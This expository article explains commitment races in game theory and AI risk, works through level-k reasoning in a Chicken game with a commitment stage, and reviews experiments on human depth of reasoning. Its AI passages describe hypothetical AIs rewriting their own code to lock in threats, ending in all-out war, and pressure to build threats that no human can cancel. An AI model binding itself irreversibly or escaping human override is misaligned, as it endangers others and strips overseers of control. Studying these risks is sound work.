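# How agents with limited strategic reasoning respond to rivals' commitments

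## What a commitment race asks of the agents in it

In a commitment race, each of several agents gains by binding itself to a course of action before it learns what the others have bound themselves to. The idea comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In bargaining, a party that visibly gives up its freedom to back down can leave the other side with no better option than backing down itself. When both sides see that advantage, both have reason to hurry, and both may commit before either knows what the other has done. Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) took up the idea because software agents may be able to bind themselves more firmly than people can.

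The advantage of making a commitment depends on how the other side reacts. In a game of chicken, a driver who throws away the steering wheel gains nothing if the rival doesn't see it happen or thinks there is a spare. Classical game theory usually avoids this problem by assuming that players notice every visible move and reason about one another without limit. Experimental economists more often model people as stopping after a few steps of "I think that you think". It is hard to tell from existing evidence whether such agents would enter a commitment race at all, because few studies have measured depth of reasoning and responses to commitments in the same experiment.

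### Commitment, credibility and Chicken

A commitment is a step an agent takes to change what others do by removing or penalising its own later options. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a Cooperative AI Foundation report on what can go wrong when many AI systems interact, uses nearly the same definition, in which an actor binds itself so that going back is impossible or leaves it worse off. A commitment is binding when the agent cannot revoke it. An announcement is weaker because the speaker can ignore it without penalty, and so is a pledge that the speaker can drop by accepting a penalty.

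A commitment is credible when the other party believes the agent will carry it out, so credibility depends on the audience as well as on how the agent binds itself. In a game of chicken, a driver who has thrown out the steering wheel may still face a rival who suspects a trick, and a good bluffer who has only hidden the wheel under the seat may be believed. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* treats a commitment mechanism as a way for an agent to bind itself that outsiders can also believe. Its example is a steering wheel thrown out in full view.

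The steering wheel example comes from Chicken, a game in which two drivers head straight at each other. Each driver does best by going straight while the other swerves, and both do worst if neither swerves. The table below lists the payoffs, with the row driver's first in each cell.

| | Rival swerves | Rival goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Driver swerves | 2, 2 | 1, 4 |
| Driver goes straight | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

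Suppose a driver thinks the rival will go straight with probability p. Swerving then has an expected payoff of 2 − p, and going straight has an expected payoff of 4 − 4p, so swerving is better only when p is above two thirds.

If neither driver can commit, there is an equilibrium in which each goes straight two thirds of the time. Each then gets 4/3 on average, and they crash in four games out of nine. If one driver, the leader, throws out the steering wheel where the other, the follower, can see it, the follower gets 1 by swerving and 0 by going straight. The follower therefore swerves, and the leader gets 4.

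A leader can commit to going straight by accepting a penalty for swerving, just as it can by giving up its steering wheel. If the penalty is more than 1, going straight gives the leader a higher payoff whatever the rival does. The follower has more to work out in this case, since it must also trust the leader to respond to the penalty, whereas a leader without a wheel has no choice left.

### Kokotajlo's argument

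Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The Commitment Races problem*, a post on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, that consequentialists will be drawn into such races. He uses the word narrowly, for agents that choose entirely by the expected consequences of their actions. They give no weight to history, so it does not matter to them whether someone's earlier malice produced the options they now face.

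Kokotajlo calls consequentialists bullies because they will threaten anyone they expect to give in without retaliating, and cowards because they adapt to whatever incentives others have set up. A consequentialist under threat gives in if refusing would leave it worse off. Reputation can change that decision. For example, a child will not hand over lunch money if doing so invites more bullying next week. Kokotajlo worries about cases where the stakes are too high, or reputation too weak, for that to matter. In those cases, whoever commits first can largely control the behaviour of whoever commits later.

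He adds that the advantage can survive repeated play and cites the folk theorem, which shows that many different arrangements can be stable when the same players keep meeting. The theorem does not determine which arrangement they will end up with. It is plausible that the first to commit gets to pick it, but that is not part of the theorem.

Being first in a commitment race depends on when the rival learns of a commitment, not on when it was made. Agents find out about each other gradually, each on its own timeline, and at every point a consequentialist gives way to the commitments it has learned of so far. Suppose one driver in a game of Chicken throws away the steering wheel on Monday, and the other does the same on Tuesday without having heard. The Monday driver gains nothing by acting earlier. An agent that commits years later can still be first if its rival learns of the commitment before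 deciding how to act.

Kokotajlo thinks that agents that can inspect or predict each other's thinking cannot bluff, and that they face constant pressure to commit before thinking any longer. He connects this with becoming an "updateless" agent, which he writes is like making a whole bunch of commitments at once. An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best from some fixed starting point and does not revise it in light of what it learns afterwards.

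Commitment races do damage because agents commit in haste. In the simplest case, two drivers discard their steering wheels at the same moment and get 0 each. In Kokotajlo's fuller example, two artificial general intelligences (AI systems with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities) think for a while about game theory and then modify themselves to resist and heavily punish anyone who bullies them. But they define bullying slightly differently. One counts any demand beyond the Nash bargaining solution, which is the split that maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of its maximum possible gain. Many years later they meet and end up in all-out war.

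Kokotajlo gives no numbers for the example, but a small case shows how it can happen. Let A and B divide one unit of a resource, with A's benefit proportional to its share x and B's benefit equal to the square root of its share, 1 − x. The Nash product, x√(1 − x), is largest at x = 2/3. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule requires x = √(1 − x), so x is about 0.618. If A follows Nash, it insists on 66.7 per cent, and if B follows Kalai-Smorodinsky, it insists on 38.2 per cent. The claims total 104.9 per cent, and each AI has bound itself to punish the other for the excess. If the rules are swapped, the claims total only 95.1 per cent and do not conflict. So a difference over fairness leads to war only if each side's rule also favours that side. Both commitments were defensive, and neither AI set out to extort anything.

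Kokotajlo argues that even capable agents could fall into the trap of a commitment race because of when they commit. An agent has a motive to learn more before doing anything drastic, but also a motive to bind itself while it can still influence others. The second motive pushes it to act sooner than would otherwise be best, so it may be less wise when it commits than it later becomes. He compares this to the centipede game, in which two players take turns either passing a growing pot or taking the larger part of it. Both do well if the passing goes on for a long time, but each would like to stop it one turn before the other does.

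He also considers the objection that threats and costly fights are rare among people today. He answers that an AI could make a devastating commitment by altering its own code, and that others could find this commitment easier to believe than a person's. He also suggests that some AI bullies may be hard for their victims to punish and may have less reason to care about their reputation. He adds that people do make brutal threats, particularly where no authority governs them.

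He says it would be nice if an AI gullible enough to fall for "commit now before the others do" were too gullible to hurt anyone, but that nobody should count on it. He also describes a friend who, as a toddler, would threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. She understood the idea of a threat long before she had any judgement about using one, and her threat was harmless only because she could not bind herself to it.

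The post is an informal argument with no model or data. Kokotajlo called its claims strong, vaguely stated and weakly held, and closed by saying he was not certain the problem was big. In September 2020 he added that he thought it was among the most important things to think about.

### The concern in recent work on AI systems

Hammond and colleagues treat commitment races as part of a wider problem with credible commitments. Agents that cannot make credible promises lose out on deals, so people will want to build AI systems that can make them, but the same ability lets a system make credible threats. The researchers also see pressure to remove humans from the decision, because some threats are credible only to the extent that no human can cancel them. Their historical example is the Soviet Perimeter system, often called Dead Hand, which was meant to guarantee a nuclear launch even if the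 country's leaders were incapacitated. If several actors set up incompatible devices of this sort, the result may be a commitment race or open conflict. Their report also notes that commitments can protect an agent from threats, as a policy of never negotiating with terrorists is supposed to do, and that agents with commitment powers are not yet widespread.

In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (April 2026), DiGiovanni describes a commitment race with a specific mechanism. Two AIs contest a resource, and each can lock a successor agent into demanding 60 per cent of it. Each AI takes time to verify the other's commitment, so both may lock in their demands during the delay, for a total of 120 per cent. DiGiovanni also worries that human overseers might make hasty, crude commitments that rule out better arrangements later. The agenda proposes testing whether current models endorse irreversible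 commitments without considering alternatives.

A commitment race can happen outside a war or standoff. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* uses the economist Thomas Schelling's broad sense of bargaining, which covers any attempt to resolve a dispute over resources, from algorithmic trading and lawsuits to diplomacy between national AI projects.

### What the rival has to do

In all these versions an agent binds itself because of what it expects a rival to do next. The expectation has four parts:

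1. The rival learns of the commitment while it can still change its own course.
2. The rival takes the commitment to be binding.
3. The rival replies in its own interest, which in Chicken means accepting 1 rather than 0.
4. The agent that binds itself can predict all of this in advance.

By Kokotajlo's definition, a consequentialist is a coward, meaning that it makes the self-interested reply to a rival's commitment. A bully has to predict its rival's reply, because a threat is worth making only against someone who seems likely to yield. Whether agents learn of a rival's commitment and believe it depends more on circumstances, such as how closely they watch each other and whether one can check the other's code.

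A race can end badly even when all four usually hold. Agents hurry to commit because they expect the rival to learn of the commitment in time, and they end up in conflict when that forecast is wrong. In DiGiovanni's example, both AIs might have been willing to yield to a demand they knew about, but the delay kept each from knowing about the other's.

With the Chicken payoffs, an agent can have reason to bind itself while its rival still doubts the commitment too much to yield. If the rival gives way with probability q, binding has an expected payoff of 4q. An agent that otherwise expects to be the follower, with a payoff of 1, gains by binding if q exceeds one quarter. An agent that could otherwise count on both drivers swerving, with a payoff of 2, gains if q exceeds one half. A follower swerves only if it puts the chance of the other going straight above two thirds.

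People also refuse to yield for reasons outside the payoff table. Kokotajlo recalls a board game in which a friend said he was committed to making Kokotajlo lose if Kokotajlo played a certain move. Kokotajlo did not comply. The friend had only announced the commitment, but people who dislike bullying may reject even a threat they believe.

### Ways of describing how far an agent reasons

Depth of reasoning is the number of "I think that you think" steps an agent takes before it acts. *Level-k Thinking in the Extensive Form* (Schipper and Zhou, 2024) quotes a 1928 example from the economist Oskar Morgenstern, in which Sherlock Holmes flees Moriarty by train. Holmes gets off before Dover because he expects Moriarty to race ahead to Dover. A cleverer Moriarty would foresee this and go to the earlier station, so Holmes should then stay on the train, and so on without end.

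Level-k models cut this regress off at a chosen step. The modeller first specifies how a player who does not think strategically, called level 0, would behave, often by assuming that every action is equally likely. A level-1 player picks the best response to level 0, a level-2 player picks the best response to level 1, and so on. Schipper and Zhou stress that modellers do not suppose anyone actually plays at level 0, which exists only as a belief of level-1 players.

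The standard illustration of limited strategic reasoning is a guessing game. Everyone in a large group names a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. Level-0 players guess at random and average 50. Level-1 players therefore guess two thirds of 50, about 33.3, level-2 players guess 22.2 and level-3 players guess 14.8. Players who reasoned without limit, and expected everyone else to do so, would all guess 0. But a guess of 0 would do badly in a room full of level-1 players, where the average is 33.3 and the best guess is 22.2. A player does best by reasoning one step further than the rest of the group, and reasoning beyond that can lose the game.

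A cognitive hierarchy relaxes one awkward feature of this model, namely that a level-3 player is sure that everyone else is at exactly level 2. Each level instead best-responds to a mixture of all the levels below it. In the usual form the proportion of players at level k follows a Poisson distribution:

f(k) = e^(−τ) τ^k / k!

Here τ (tau) is the average number of steps that players take. A level-k player knows the relative proportions of the lower levels but leaves out its own level and everything above it. With τ set to 1 for illustration, 37 per cent of players are at level 0, 37 per cent at level 1, 18 per cent at level 2 and 6 per cent at level 3. A level-2 player thinks that the others divide evenly between levels 0 and 1. In the guessing game it expects an average of 41.7 and guesses 27.8, compared with 22.2 in the plain level-k model. The difference matters for commitments because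 a player in a cognitive hierarchy always allows for some rivals who do not think strategically and may ignore a discarded steering wheel.

Schipper and Zhou prove that any action that survives unlimited reasoning about rational opponents also counts as level-1 play under some belief about how level-0 players behave. An estimate of someone's depth of reasoning therefore means little unless the researcher specifies level-0 behaviour beforehand. Schipper and Zhou also admit that they do not know how level-k thinking relates to what happens in the brain. In experiments they cite, people's behaviour depends on how deeply they think their opponents reason, so a low level in one game may reflect a low opinion of the opponent.

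Schipper and Zhou study games that unfold over time, as any game with a visible commitment does. In their model, a player assumes that an opponent reasons at the highest level, below the player's own, that fits the opponent's moves so far. A follower who sees a leader throw away the steering wheel may therefore learn something about how the leader thinks, as well as what the leader can no longer do.

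Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, wishes and other mental states to someone else. Psychologists measure its order by counting the mental states nested in a thought, so "she wants to go straight" is first order and "she thinks I want to go straight" is second order. These orders do not translate directly into the levels of level-k models. A level-1 player can choose well against random play without thinking about the opponent's mind, and a person who reports second-order beliefs correctly in a story may still fail to use them when choosing a move.

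## How many steps of reasoning each part of the race needs

Adding one stage to Chicken turns it into a small commitment race. Solving this game level by level shows how much reasoning each part takes. Before driving, the players choose simultaneously whether to bind themselves visibly to going straight or to wait. A player that waited then sees whether the other is bound, and chooses whether to swerve or go straight. If both waited, they play ordinary Chicken. The payoffs are still 4 for winning, 1 for yielding, 2 each if both swerve and 0 each in a crash.

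This set-up assumes that players see every commitment and know it is binding. Faulty or costly observation would add further difficulties. The calculation is an illustration for one set of payoffs, and nobody has run this exact game with people whose depth of reasoning they had measured. The method has a precedent in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Behavior in the Action Commitment Game* (Carvalho and Santos-Pinto, 2013), which studies two firms that can each commit early to a production level. Its level-0 players randomise at every decision, and higher-level players work backwards from the last decision.

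### The game solved level by level

Level 0 binds itself half the time. When it waits, it swerves or goes straight with equal probability, whatever it has seen.

A level-1 player expects to meet a level-0 player, which binds itself half the time and otherwise drives at random. If the level-1 player binds itself, it gets 0 from crashing into a bound rival and an average of 2 against a random driver, so binding is worth 1. If it waits, it can swerve when it sees a commitment, for a payoff of 1. When it sees none, it faces a random driver, against whom going straight is worth 2 and swerving 1.5, so it goes straight. Waiting is therefore worth 1.5, and the level-1 player waits. Binding would give up the chance to see whether the rival has committed, without changing what a random driver does.

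A level-2 player expects its rival to swerve when the rival sees a commitment and to go straight otherwise. The player therefore binds itself, expecting to get 4. If it waited, the best it could do would be to swerve and get 1.

A level-3 player expects its rival to have already bound itself. Binding itself too would make a crash certain, so it waits and swerves, for a payoff of 1. If it unexpectedly sees no commitment, then under the rule that Schipper and Zhou use, it assumes the rival is at the highest level consistent with what it has seen. A level-2 rival would have bound itself, so the level-3 player concludes that the rival is at level 1 and about to go straight, and it swerves in this case too.

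A level-4 player expects its rival to swerve whatever happens, so it gets 4 whether it binds itself or waits and goes straight. A slight chance that the rival is at level 1 makes binding better, because a level-1 rival yields only to a commitment. A slight chance that the rival is at level 2 makes waiting better, because it avoids a crash. In the table below, the level-4 player binds itself, and the row player's payoff comes first in each cell.

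| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 4 | 4, 1 | 1, 4 |
| Level 2 | 4, 1 | 0, 0 | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Level 3 | 1, 4 | 1, 4 | 2, 2 | 1, 4 |
| Level 4 | 4, 1 | 0, 0 | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Two level-1 players crash although neither has made a commitment, because each assumes the other is driving at random. Two level-2 players crash because both commit, each sure that the other will wait and look. Only the level-2 crash comes from a commitment race, but a researcher who recorded only the crashes could not tell the two cases apart. A level-2 player beats rivals at levels 1 and 3. Two level-3 players each expect a committed rival, so both act cautiously and get the best result that any pair reaches without one yielding to the other.

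Average payoffs do not rise steadily with a player's level of reasoning. In a population split equally among levels 1, 2 and 3, a level-2 player averages 2.67, a level-1 player 1.67 and a level-3 player 1.33. Behavior also cycles as the level rises. If level-4 players commit, a level-5 player behaves exactly like a level-1 player and the cycle restarts. If level-4 players wait, they are already behaving like level-1 players, so the cycle restarts one level sooner. Schipper and Zhou find a similar cycle in a variant of matching pennies, a game in which one player wants the two choices to match and the other wants them to differ.

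The commitment stage matters most to the level-2 player. In ordinary Chicken with these payoffs, odd levels go straight and even levels swerve, so a level-2 player would yield to a level-1 player and get 1. The chance to commit lets the level-2 player get 4 against the same rival. Ellingsen and Östling (2009), in *When Does Communication Improve Coordination?*, derive the same alternation between odd and even levels for a family of Chicken games.

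Unlimited reasoning would not make the game safer. Suppose both players reason without limit, neither has a reason to expect to lead, and they play the mixed equilibrium of ordinary Chicken if both wait. Each then binds itself with probability 8/11. They crash 56 per cent of the time and get an average payoff of 1.09 each, compared with 44 per cent and 1.33 without the commitment stage. The equal mixture of levels 1, 2 and 3 crashes in only 22 per cent of meetings, mostly because its members do different things, whereas a population of only level-2 players would crash every time.

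### Replying to a commitment and anticipating a reply

Swerving for a rival's commitment takes very little reasoning, and every level from 1 upwards does it if it has waited and sees that the commitment is binding. A level-1 player only compares its own payoffs, 1 for swerving and 0 for crashing. It does not need to know what the rival wants or why the rival threw away the wheel, and it would also swerve if a boulder were rolling towards it. *Bargaining Tactics* (Miller, 2005), a set of lecture notes on Chicken and related games, describes a player who tries to seem like a "force of nature" so that the other side's only reasonable response is to limit the damage, which a player that really has no steering wheel can do without pretending.

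Committing to influence a rival takes more reasoning, because the payoff depends on what the rival does next. The player who commits has to expect the rival to notice the commitment, prefer a payoff of 1 to 0 and act on that preference. In theory-of-mind terms, "she would rather swerve than crash" and "she will believe that my car can't turn" are both first-order thoughts, the first about her desires and the second about her beliefs. Someone who has seen other drivers swerve for cars without steering wheels might rely on that pattern without thinking about anyone's beliefs. But this still involves predicting how rivals respond, and a player who thinks that rivals drive at random has no reason to commit.

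A commitment alone is therefore weak evidence of strategic reasoning. In this game, a level-0 player commits half the time for no reason and benefits from this against a level-1 player, averaging 2.25 to the level-1 player's 1.5.

A follower needs less reasoning when the leader's commitment is binding. Suppose a leader keeps the wheel but accepts a visible penalty of more than 1 for swerving. A level-1 follower believes that the leader drives at random, regardless of incentives, so it ignores the penalty and goes straight, which it values at 2 against 1.5 for swerving. The two crash. A level-2 follower believes that the leader responds to its own payoffs, so the follower swerves. A penalty therefore requires one more step of reasoning from the follower than a binding commitment does, and the leader has to expect the follower to take that step.

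This separates methods that writers on threats tend to list together. *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968, a reprint of a 1959 lecture) gives four ways to make a threat plausible to its victim: binding oneself irrevocably, putting up forfeits, making the victim unsure of what would be rational, and appearing to be irrational. A forfeit is a penalty of the kind just described, and works only on a victim who thinks about the threatener's incentives. Appearing irrational may not be enough in the Chicken game, because a follower who thinks the rival is equally likely to swerve or go straight does better by going straight. The follower yields only if the apparent madness convinces it that the rival will go straight with a probability above two thirds.

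Announcements need a further assumption, that players slightly prefer to tell the truth when a lie would gain them nothing. A follower facing a car with no steering wheel does not need to judge the driver's honesty. In Ellingsen and Östling's version of Chicken, one player can say what it intends to do before both choose, but it is not bound by what it says. When going straight is the better reply to a random driver, every sender at level 1 or above announces that it will go straight and does so, and every receiver at those levels swerves, so they never crash. Level 0 does not understand the payoffs, so it has no reason to lie and says honestly what it will do. Level 1 therefore believes what it hears, and level 2 knows that it will be believed. Without the preference for truth, messages in the model have no effect.

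Some laboratory evidence suggests that predicting the reply is also the harder part to model. In *How does communication affect beliefs in one-shot games with complete information?*, Ellingsen, Östling and Wengström had people play eight two-player games once each, with one player sending a message about their intentions. The messages significantly changed beliefs and behaviour, and senders used them both to coordinate and to deceive. Nash equilibrium and the cognitive hierarchy model together explained many of the patterns, but the more sophisticated behaviour of senders was especially hard to reconcile with existing models. These messages were not commitments, so the experiment bears only indirectly on who would throw away a wheel, but it does suggest that the predictions above about leaders are less secure than those about followers.

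### How many unresponsive rivals remove the incentive

A level-2 player is certain that its rival will respond to a commitment. Real players would have doubts. Suppose that a share r of rivals go straight regardless, and that the rest go straight unless they see a commitment. Binding is then worth 4(1 − r). A player that waits finds that every rival goes straight, so it swerves and gets 1. Binding pays when

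4(1 − r) > 1, that is, when r < 3/4.

An agent that expects to end up as the follower still does better by committing when as many as seven in ten rivals will not yield. This restates the earlier condition for such an agent.

It makes no difference to the binder whether an immovable rival failed to notice the commitment, took it for a bluff, prefers a crash to giving way, or has already bound itself. Rivals that have bound themselves count towards r, so the incentive to join a race shrinks as more agents join it, and disappears once three quarters of them have committed. By then two randomly chosen agents would both be bound, and would crash, 56 per cent of the time. A plain level-2 player in effect puts r at 0, while a plain level-3 player, sure that its rival is already bound, puts it at 1.

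Miller labels the outcomes of Chicken win, compromise, lose and punishment. If W, L and P are the payoffs from winning, losing and punishment, the three-quarters threshold is (W − L)/(W − P). If the payoff from punishment, a crash, is −20 instead of 0, the threshold falls to one eighth, so a small share of stubborn rivals is enough to make binding a bad choice.

A worse crash also changes what the other players do. Once the crash payoff falls below −1, a level-1 player that sees no commitment prefers swerving to going straight against a random driver. A level-2 player can then get 4 by going straight, without committing. So in this model, a severe crash weakens the incentive to commit, at least against a rival one level lower, because that incentive is strongest when the rival would otherwise go straight.

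### What level 0 is assumed to do

Schipper and Zhou call the assumption about level 0 necessarily ad hoc, because nothing inside the theory explains it. The analysis above assumes that level 0 binds itself half the time and ignores what its rival does. It is at least as natural to assume that level 0 never thinks of binding itself, drives at random if it sees no commitment, and swerves by reflex when it sees a car with no steering wheel.

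A level-1 player now gets 4 by binding itself and at most 2 by waiting, so it binds. A level-2 player expects this, so it waits and swerves. If it unexpectedly sees no commitment, it concludes that its rival is level 0, a random driver, and goes straight. Each pattern has moved up one level, so level 2 now behaves as level 1 did before, level 3 as level 2 did, and level 4 as level 3 did.

Under this assumption, a deliberate commitment therefore takes only one step of reasoning, compared with two under the original assumption. The number depends on what level 0 is assumed to do, so it would be wrong to say that commitment "needs level 2". In both versions, though, a player commits deliberately only if it expects its rival to respond. In the second version level 0 responds by reflex, while in the first a player has to work out that a rival who cares about its own payoffs will swerve.

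Data can sometimes help to choose between starting points. Ellingsen and Östling consider a model in which some level-0 receivers copy the sender's announced action. They apply it to a close relative of Chicken in which both players get nothing if both yield. Level-1 senders would announce that they will yield but go straight, hoping the receiver will copy the announcement and yield. Ellingsen and Östling think this implausible, and point to an earlier experiment by Cooper and colleagues in which only 2 per cent of senders announced that they would yield.

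The other assumption to vary is that each player is certain of its rival's exact level. In a cognitive hierarchy, a level-3 player believes its rival could be at level 0, 1 or 2. With an average of one step (τ = 1) and the original level 0, it thinks that 40 per cent of rivals are at level 0, 40 per cent at level 1 and 20 per cent at level 2. Its expected payoff is 0.4 × 1 + 0.4 × 4 + 0.2 × 0 = 2 from binding and 1.1 from waiting, because a player who waits ends up swerving against almost everyone. The level-3 player therefore binds itself, as do players at every higher level. The even-odd pattern disappears, and all players who take two or more steps, about 26 per cent of the population, commit on purpose.

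This holds for any τ between about 0.13 and 2.3. Below that range, nearly everyone drives at random and commitments influence too few rivals. Above it, the most sophisticated players expect to meet so many others who have already committed that they prefer to wait.

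## How many steps people and language models take

In the commitment game above, a player binds itself on purpose after one or two steps of reasoning, depending on what level 0 does. Since the 1990s economists have estimated how many steps people take, mostly using games without commitments, and most estimates lie between one and three. The reason people stop there is harder to establish. Someone who takes two steps may be unable to take a third, or may see no point in it because she expects her opponent to take only one.

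### Guesses, requests and rings

The guessing game described earlier supplied some of the first estimates of how many steps people take. In *Unraveling in Guessing Games* (1995), Nagel asked groups of 15 to 18 students to guess two thirds of the group's average, and their first guesses averaged about 37. Many were close to 33 or 22, the guesses of level-1 and level-2 players, and hardly any were near 0. A single guess is weak evidence of how many steps a person took, since some people will guess 33 without taking any.

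In *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004) fitted the cognitive hierarchy to many earlier experiments and found that an average of about 1.5 steps suits many of them. With τ at 1.5, 22 per cent of players are at level 0, 33 per cent at level 1, 25 per cent at level 2, 13 per cent at level 3 and 7 per cent higher up. If the same mixture played the commitment game of the previous section, with its original level 0, the 44 per cent who take two or more steps would bind themselves on purpose, and another 11 per cent would do so at random. Both players would be bound, and crash, in about 31 per cent of meetings. But the 1.5 comes from games without commitments, and a commitment game needs its own estimate.

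Arad and Rubinstein (2012) designed *The 11–20 Money Request Game* to make each step of reasoning as easy as possible. Two players each ask for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one less than the other gets 20 shekels more. A level-0 player ignores the other player and asks for 20, so level 1 asks for 19, level 2 for 18 and level 3 for 17. Of 108 students, 6 per cent asked for 20, 12 per cent for 19, 30 per cent for 18 and 32 per cent for 17. In equilibrium half of all requests would be 15 or 16, but only 7 per cent of the students chose those numbers. Since subtracting one is easy, Arad and Rubinstein concluded, as Jin (2018) recounts in *Does Level-k Behavior Imply Level-k Thinking?*, that the students stopped because of what they believed about each other.

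Ring games can measure steps of reasoning without specifying how a level-0 player would choose. *Identifying Higher-Order Rationality* (Kneeland, 2015) used rings of four players in which each player's payoff depends on her own action and the next player's. The last player has one action that pays best whatever anyone else does. The third player can find her best action if she believes the last player will choose that one. The second player must believe that the third reasons this way, and so on back to the first. Participants took every position in turn. Kneeland estimated that 93 per cent were rational, in the sense of choosing well given some belief about the others, and that 71 per cent also believed that others were rational. She estimated that 44 per cent reasoned at least one step further and 22 per cent at least two. Adding the four shares gives an average of at least 2.3 steps.

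Changing the payoffs in a ring game can change the estimated number of steps. Friedenberg and Kneeland (2023), in *Is Bounded Reasoning about Rationality Driven by Limited Ability?*, ran four-player rings with 295 undergraduates and could classify 267 of them. On the same scale, 49 per cent stopped at one step, 31 per cent at two and 3 per cent at three, and 16 per cent reached four, for an average of about 1.9. People's levels also differ from one kind of game to another. Chen, Fong and Lin (2023), in *Measuring Higher-Order Rationality with Belief Control*, cite an experiment by Cerigioni and colleagues in which participants' levels in ring games and in guessing games had a correlation of only 0.10. Someone's measured depth in a guessing game is therefore little basis for predicting what she would do in a race to commit.

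### Ability or belief

A person's choices in a single game do not show whether she has reached her limit or has a low opinion of her opponent.

The difference affects how players respond to commitments. The follower in the last section sees her rival accept a visible penalty for swerving. At level 1 she treats the rival as a random driver, ignores the penalty and crashes. If she stopped at one step because she thought the rival was careless, the penalty gives her a reason to reconsider, since careless drivers rarely arrange to be fined for swerving. She can then take a second step and yield. If she can manage only one step, she cannot use this evidence, though she will still yield to a binding commitment. Nobody has tested this prediction with actual commitments. The experiments below address whether both kinds of player exist, and in what proportions.

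Alaoui and Penta (2014) treat depth of reasoning as something people choose, in *Endogenous Depth of Reasoning*. In their model, a person takes another step of reasoning as long as its value covers its mental cost. If c(k) is the cost of the kth step and v(k) its value, which depends on the stakes, she stops at the first k for which

c(k) ≤ v(k) and c(k + 1) > v(k + 1).

This is her cognitive bound. The model describes behaviour, and Alaoui and Penta do not claim that anyone consciously does the calculation. She plays one level above the level she expects of her opponent, up to her bound. In the 11–20 game, a person with a bound of five who expects her opponent to stop at one step plays at level 2 and asks for 18. If she thinks the opponent can reason further than she can, she plays at her bound and asks for 15.

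The model also covers a player's beliefs about how her opponent sees her. Suppose she believes the opponent could take three steps but underestimates her, thinking she can take only one. She then expects the opponent to play at level 2, so she plays at level 3 instead of the level 4 she would otherwise choose. A driver who believes her rival underestimates her would reason the same way before deciding whether to commit.

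To test the model, Alaoui and Penta used a variant of the 11–20 game in which players who ask for the same amount each get a bonus of 10. They grouped participants by degree subject or test score and told each one which group the opponent came from. In some treatments they also raised the reward for asking for exactly one less. Participants asked for lower numbers, which take more steps to reach, when the reward was higher and when they thought the opponent was more sophisticated. The opponent's group had a larger effect when the reward was small. A person's own bound doesn't depend on the opponent, so anyone who changed her request when the opponent changed must have stopped short of her bound against at least one of them.

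Commitment races tend to involve high stakes, but higher stakes make people more sophisticated only up to a point. In *Incentives and Strategic Behaviour*, Esteban-Casanelles and Gonçalves (2020) recruited more than 1,600 people online to make one paid choice each in one of two games, and varied the participant's own bonus and the opponent's bonus separately. Players can solve the simpler game by ruling out bad choices twice, and the harder one by doing so three times. A higher bonus of their own made participants choose the level-2 action more often in both games and take over 40 per cent longer to decide. But it did not make them choose the level-3 action, the solution to the harder game, any more often. Raising the opponent's bonus had similar but much weaker effects. Esteban-Casanelles and Gonçalves warn against applying their results to extreme stakes, which can make people perform worse.

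Unlike those two experiments, Jin's separates individuals who cannot reason further from those who choose not to. It does this by changing the order of moves in a ring game. Suppose Ann's payoff depends on what Bob does, Bob's depends on what Charlie does, and Charlie has one action that is always best. When everyone moves at once, Ann may choose badly because she cannot follow the chain or because she doubts that Bob has worked out what Charlie will do. In Jin's other version, Bob sees Charlie's action before choosing, so Ann has to trust only that Bob will respond sensibly to it. If she still chooses badly, doubts about Bob's ability to predict Charlie cannot explain it.

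Jin ran this with rings of four players and analysed 179 participants. Of the 50 who played at level 2 when everyone moved at once, 21 failed the extra step in the sequential game, 21 managed it, and 8 fit neither group. Of the 39 who played at level 3, 20 failed, 15 managed it, and 4 fit neither group. Ability and belief therefore each limited roughly equal numbers of people. On a short test of whether people check their first intuition, the level-2 players who managed the extra step did much better than those who failed it. Among players at level 3 and above, the two groups' scores did not differ significantly.

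Jin's sequential game resembles a commitment game, since in both a player has to predict the reply of someone who will see an earlier move. Letting Bob see that move was enough for 36 of the 89 participants at levels 2 and 3 to succeed, but 41 still failed. However, Jin's participants had to connect three or more choices, while a leader who throws out a steering wheel has to predict only one reply. The participants' failure therefore does not show that people would be unable to foresee a rival swerving.

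Chen and colleagues removed doubts about the opponent in another way, by having people play against computers they knew were fully rational. The same people also played against choices that human participants had made earlier. They reached higher levels against the computers, and their levels were more stable. Against the computers, 38 per cent stayed at the same level across ring games and guessing games, about 6 percentage points more than expected by chance. The instability in earlier experiments therefore seems to come partly from people's changing opinions of their opponents. This suggests that an AI system's reputation for rationality would affect how far a human reasons when facing it.

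### Doubting a rival without dismissing it

People who doubt that a rival is rational may still have definite ideas about how the rival will behave. Friedenberg and Kneeland tested for this with pairs of ring games. Between the two games they rearranged the first player's payoffs, so that the same options had different labels, and left everyone else's payoffs unchanged. If the second player thinks the first ignores payoffs, she has no reason to choose differently in the two games. If she thinks the first follows a rule based on payoffs, she expects the first to choose the same option under its new label, and adjusts her own choice. The rule can be foolish, as in Friedenberg and Kneeland's example of a player who always goes for an option that might pay 6 because 6 is her lucky number.

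Friedenberg and Kneeland found that 60 per cent of the participants they could classify reasoned further about other people's rules than about other people's rationality. Half reasoned about rules through all four levels the experiment could detect, but only 16 per cent reasoned that far about rationality. The 60 per cent estimate is conservative, because they assigned each person the most reasoning about rationality and the least reasoning about rules that fit their choices. Participants who reasoned further about rules than about rationality generally earned slightly more than others who reasoned equally far about rules.

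Such a person can cope well with a rival's commitment. She can suppose that the rival follows a rule of never backing down in public, and treat the discarded steering wheel as evidence of that rule. As a leader, she would hesitate only if she thought such rivals were common.

Level-k models also leave out players who suspect that their opponents reason further than they do, because each level believes that everyone else is lower. In *Magic Mirror on the Wall, Who Is the Smartest One of All?*, Halevy, Hoelzemann and Kneeland (2022) looked for people who do not fit this assumption. They asked 235 students to choose an action in each of several games and then to put a price on playing the game with that action. The table gives the payoffs, in Canadian dollars, from one action in each of the two main games.

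| | Opponent plays A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable game, action c | 12 | 8 | 0 | none |
| Open game, action a | 0 | 12 | 13 | 11 |

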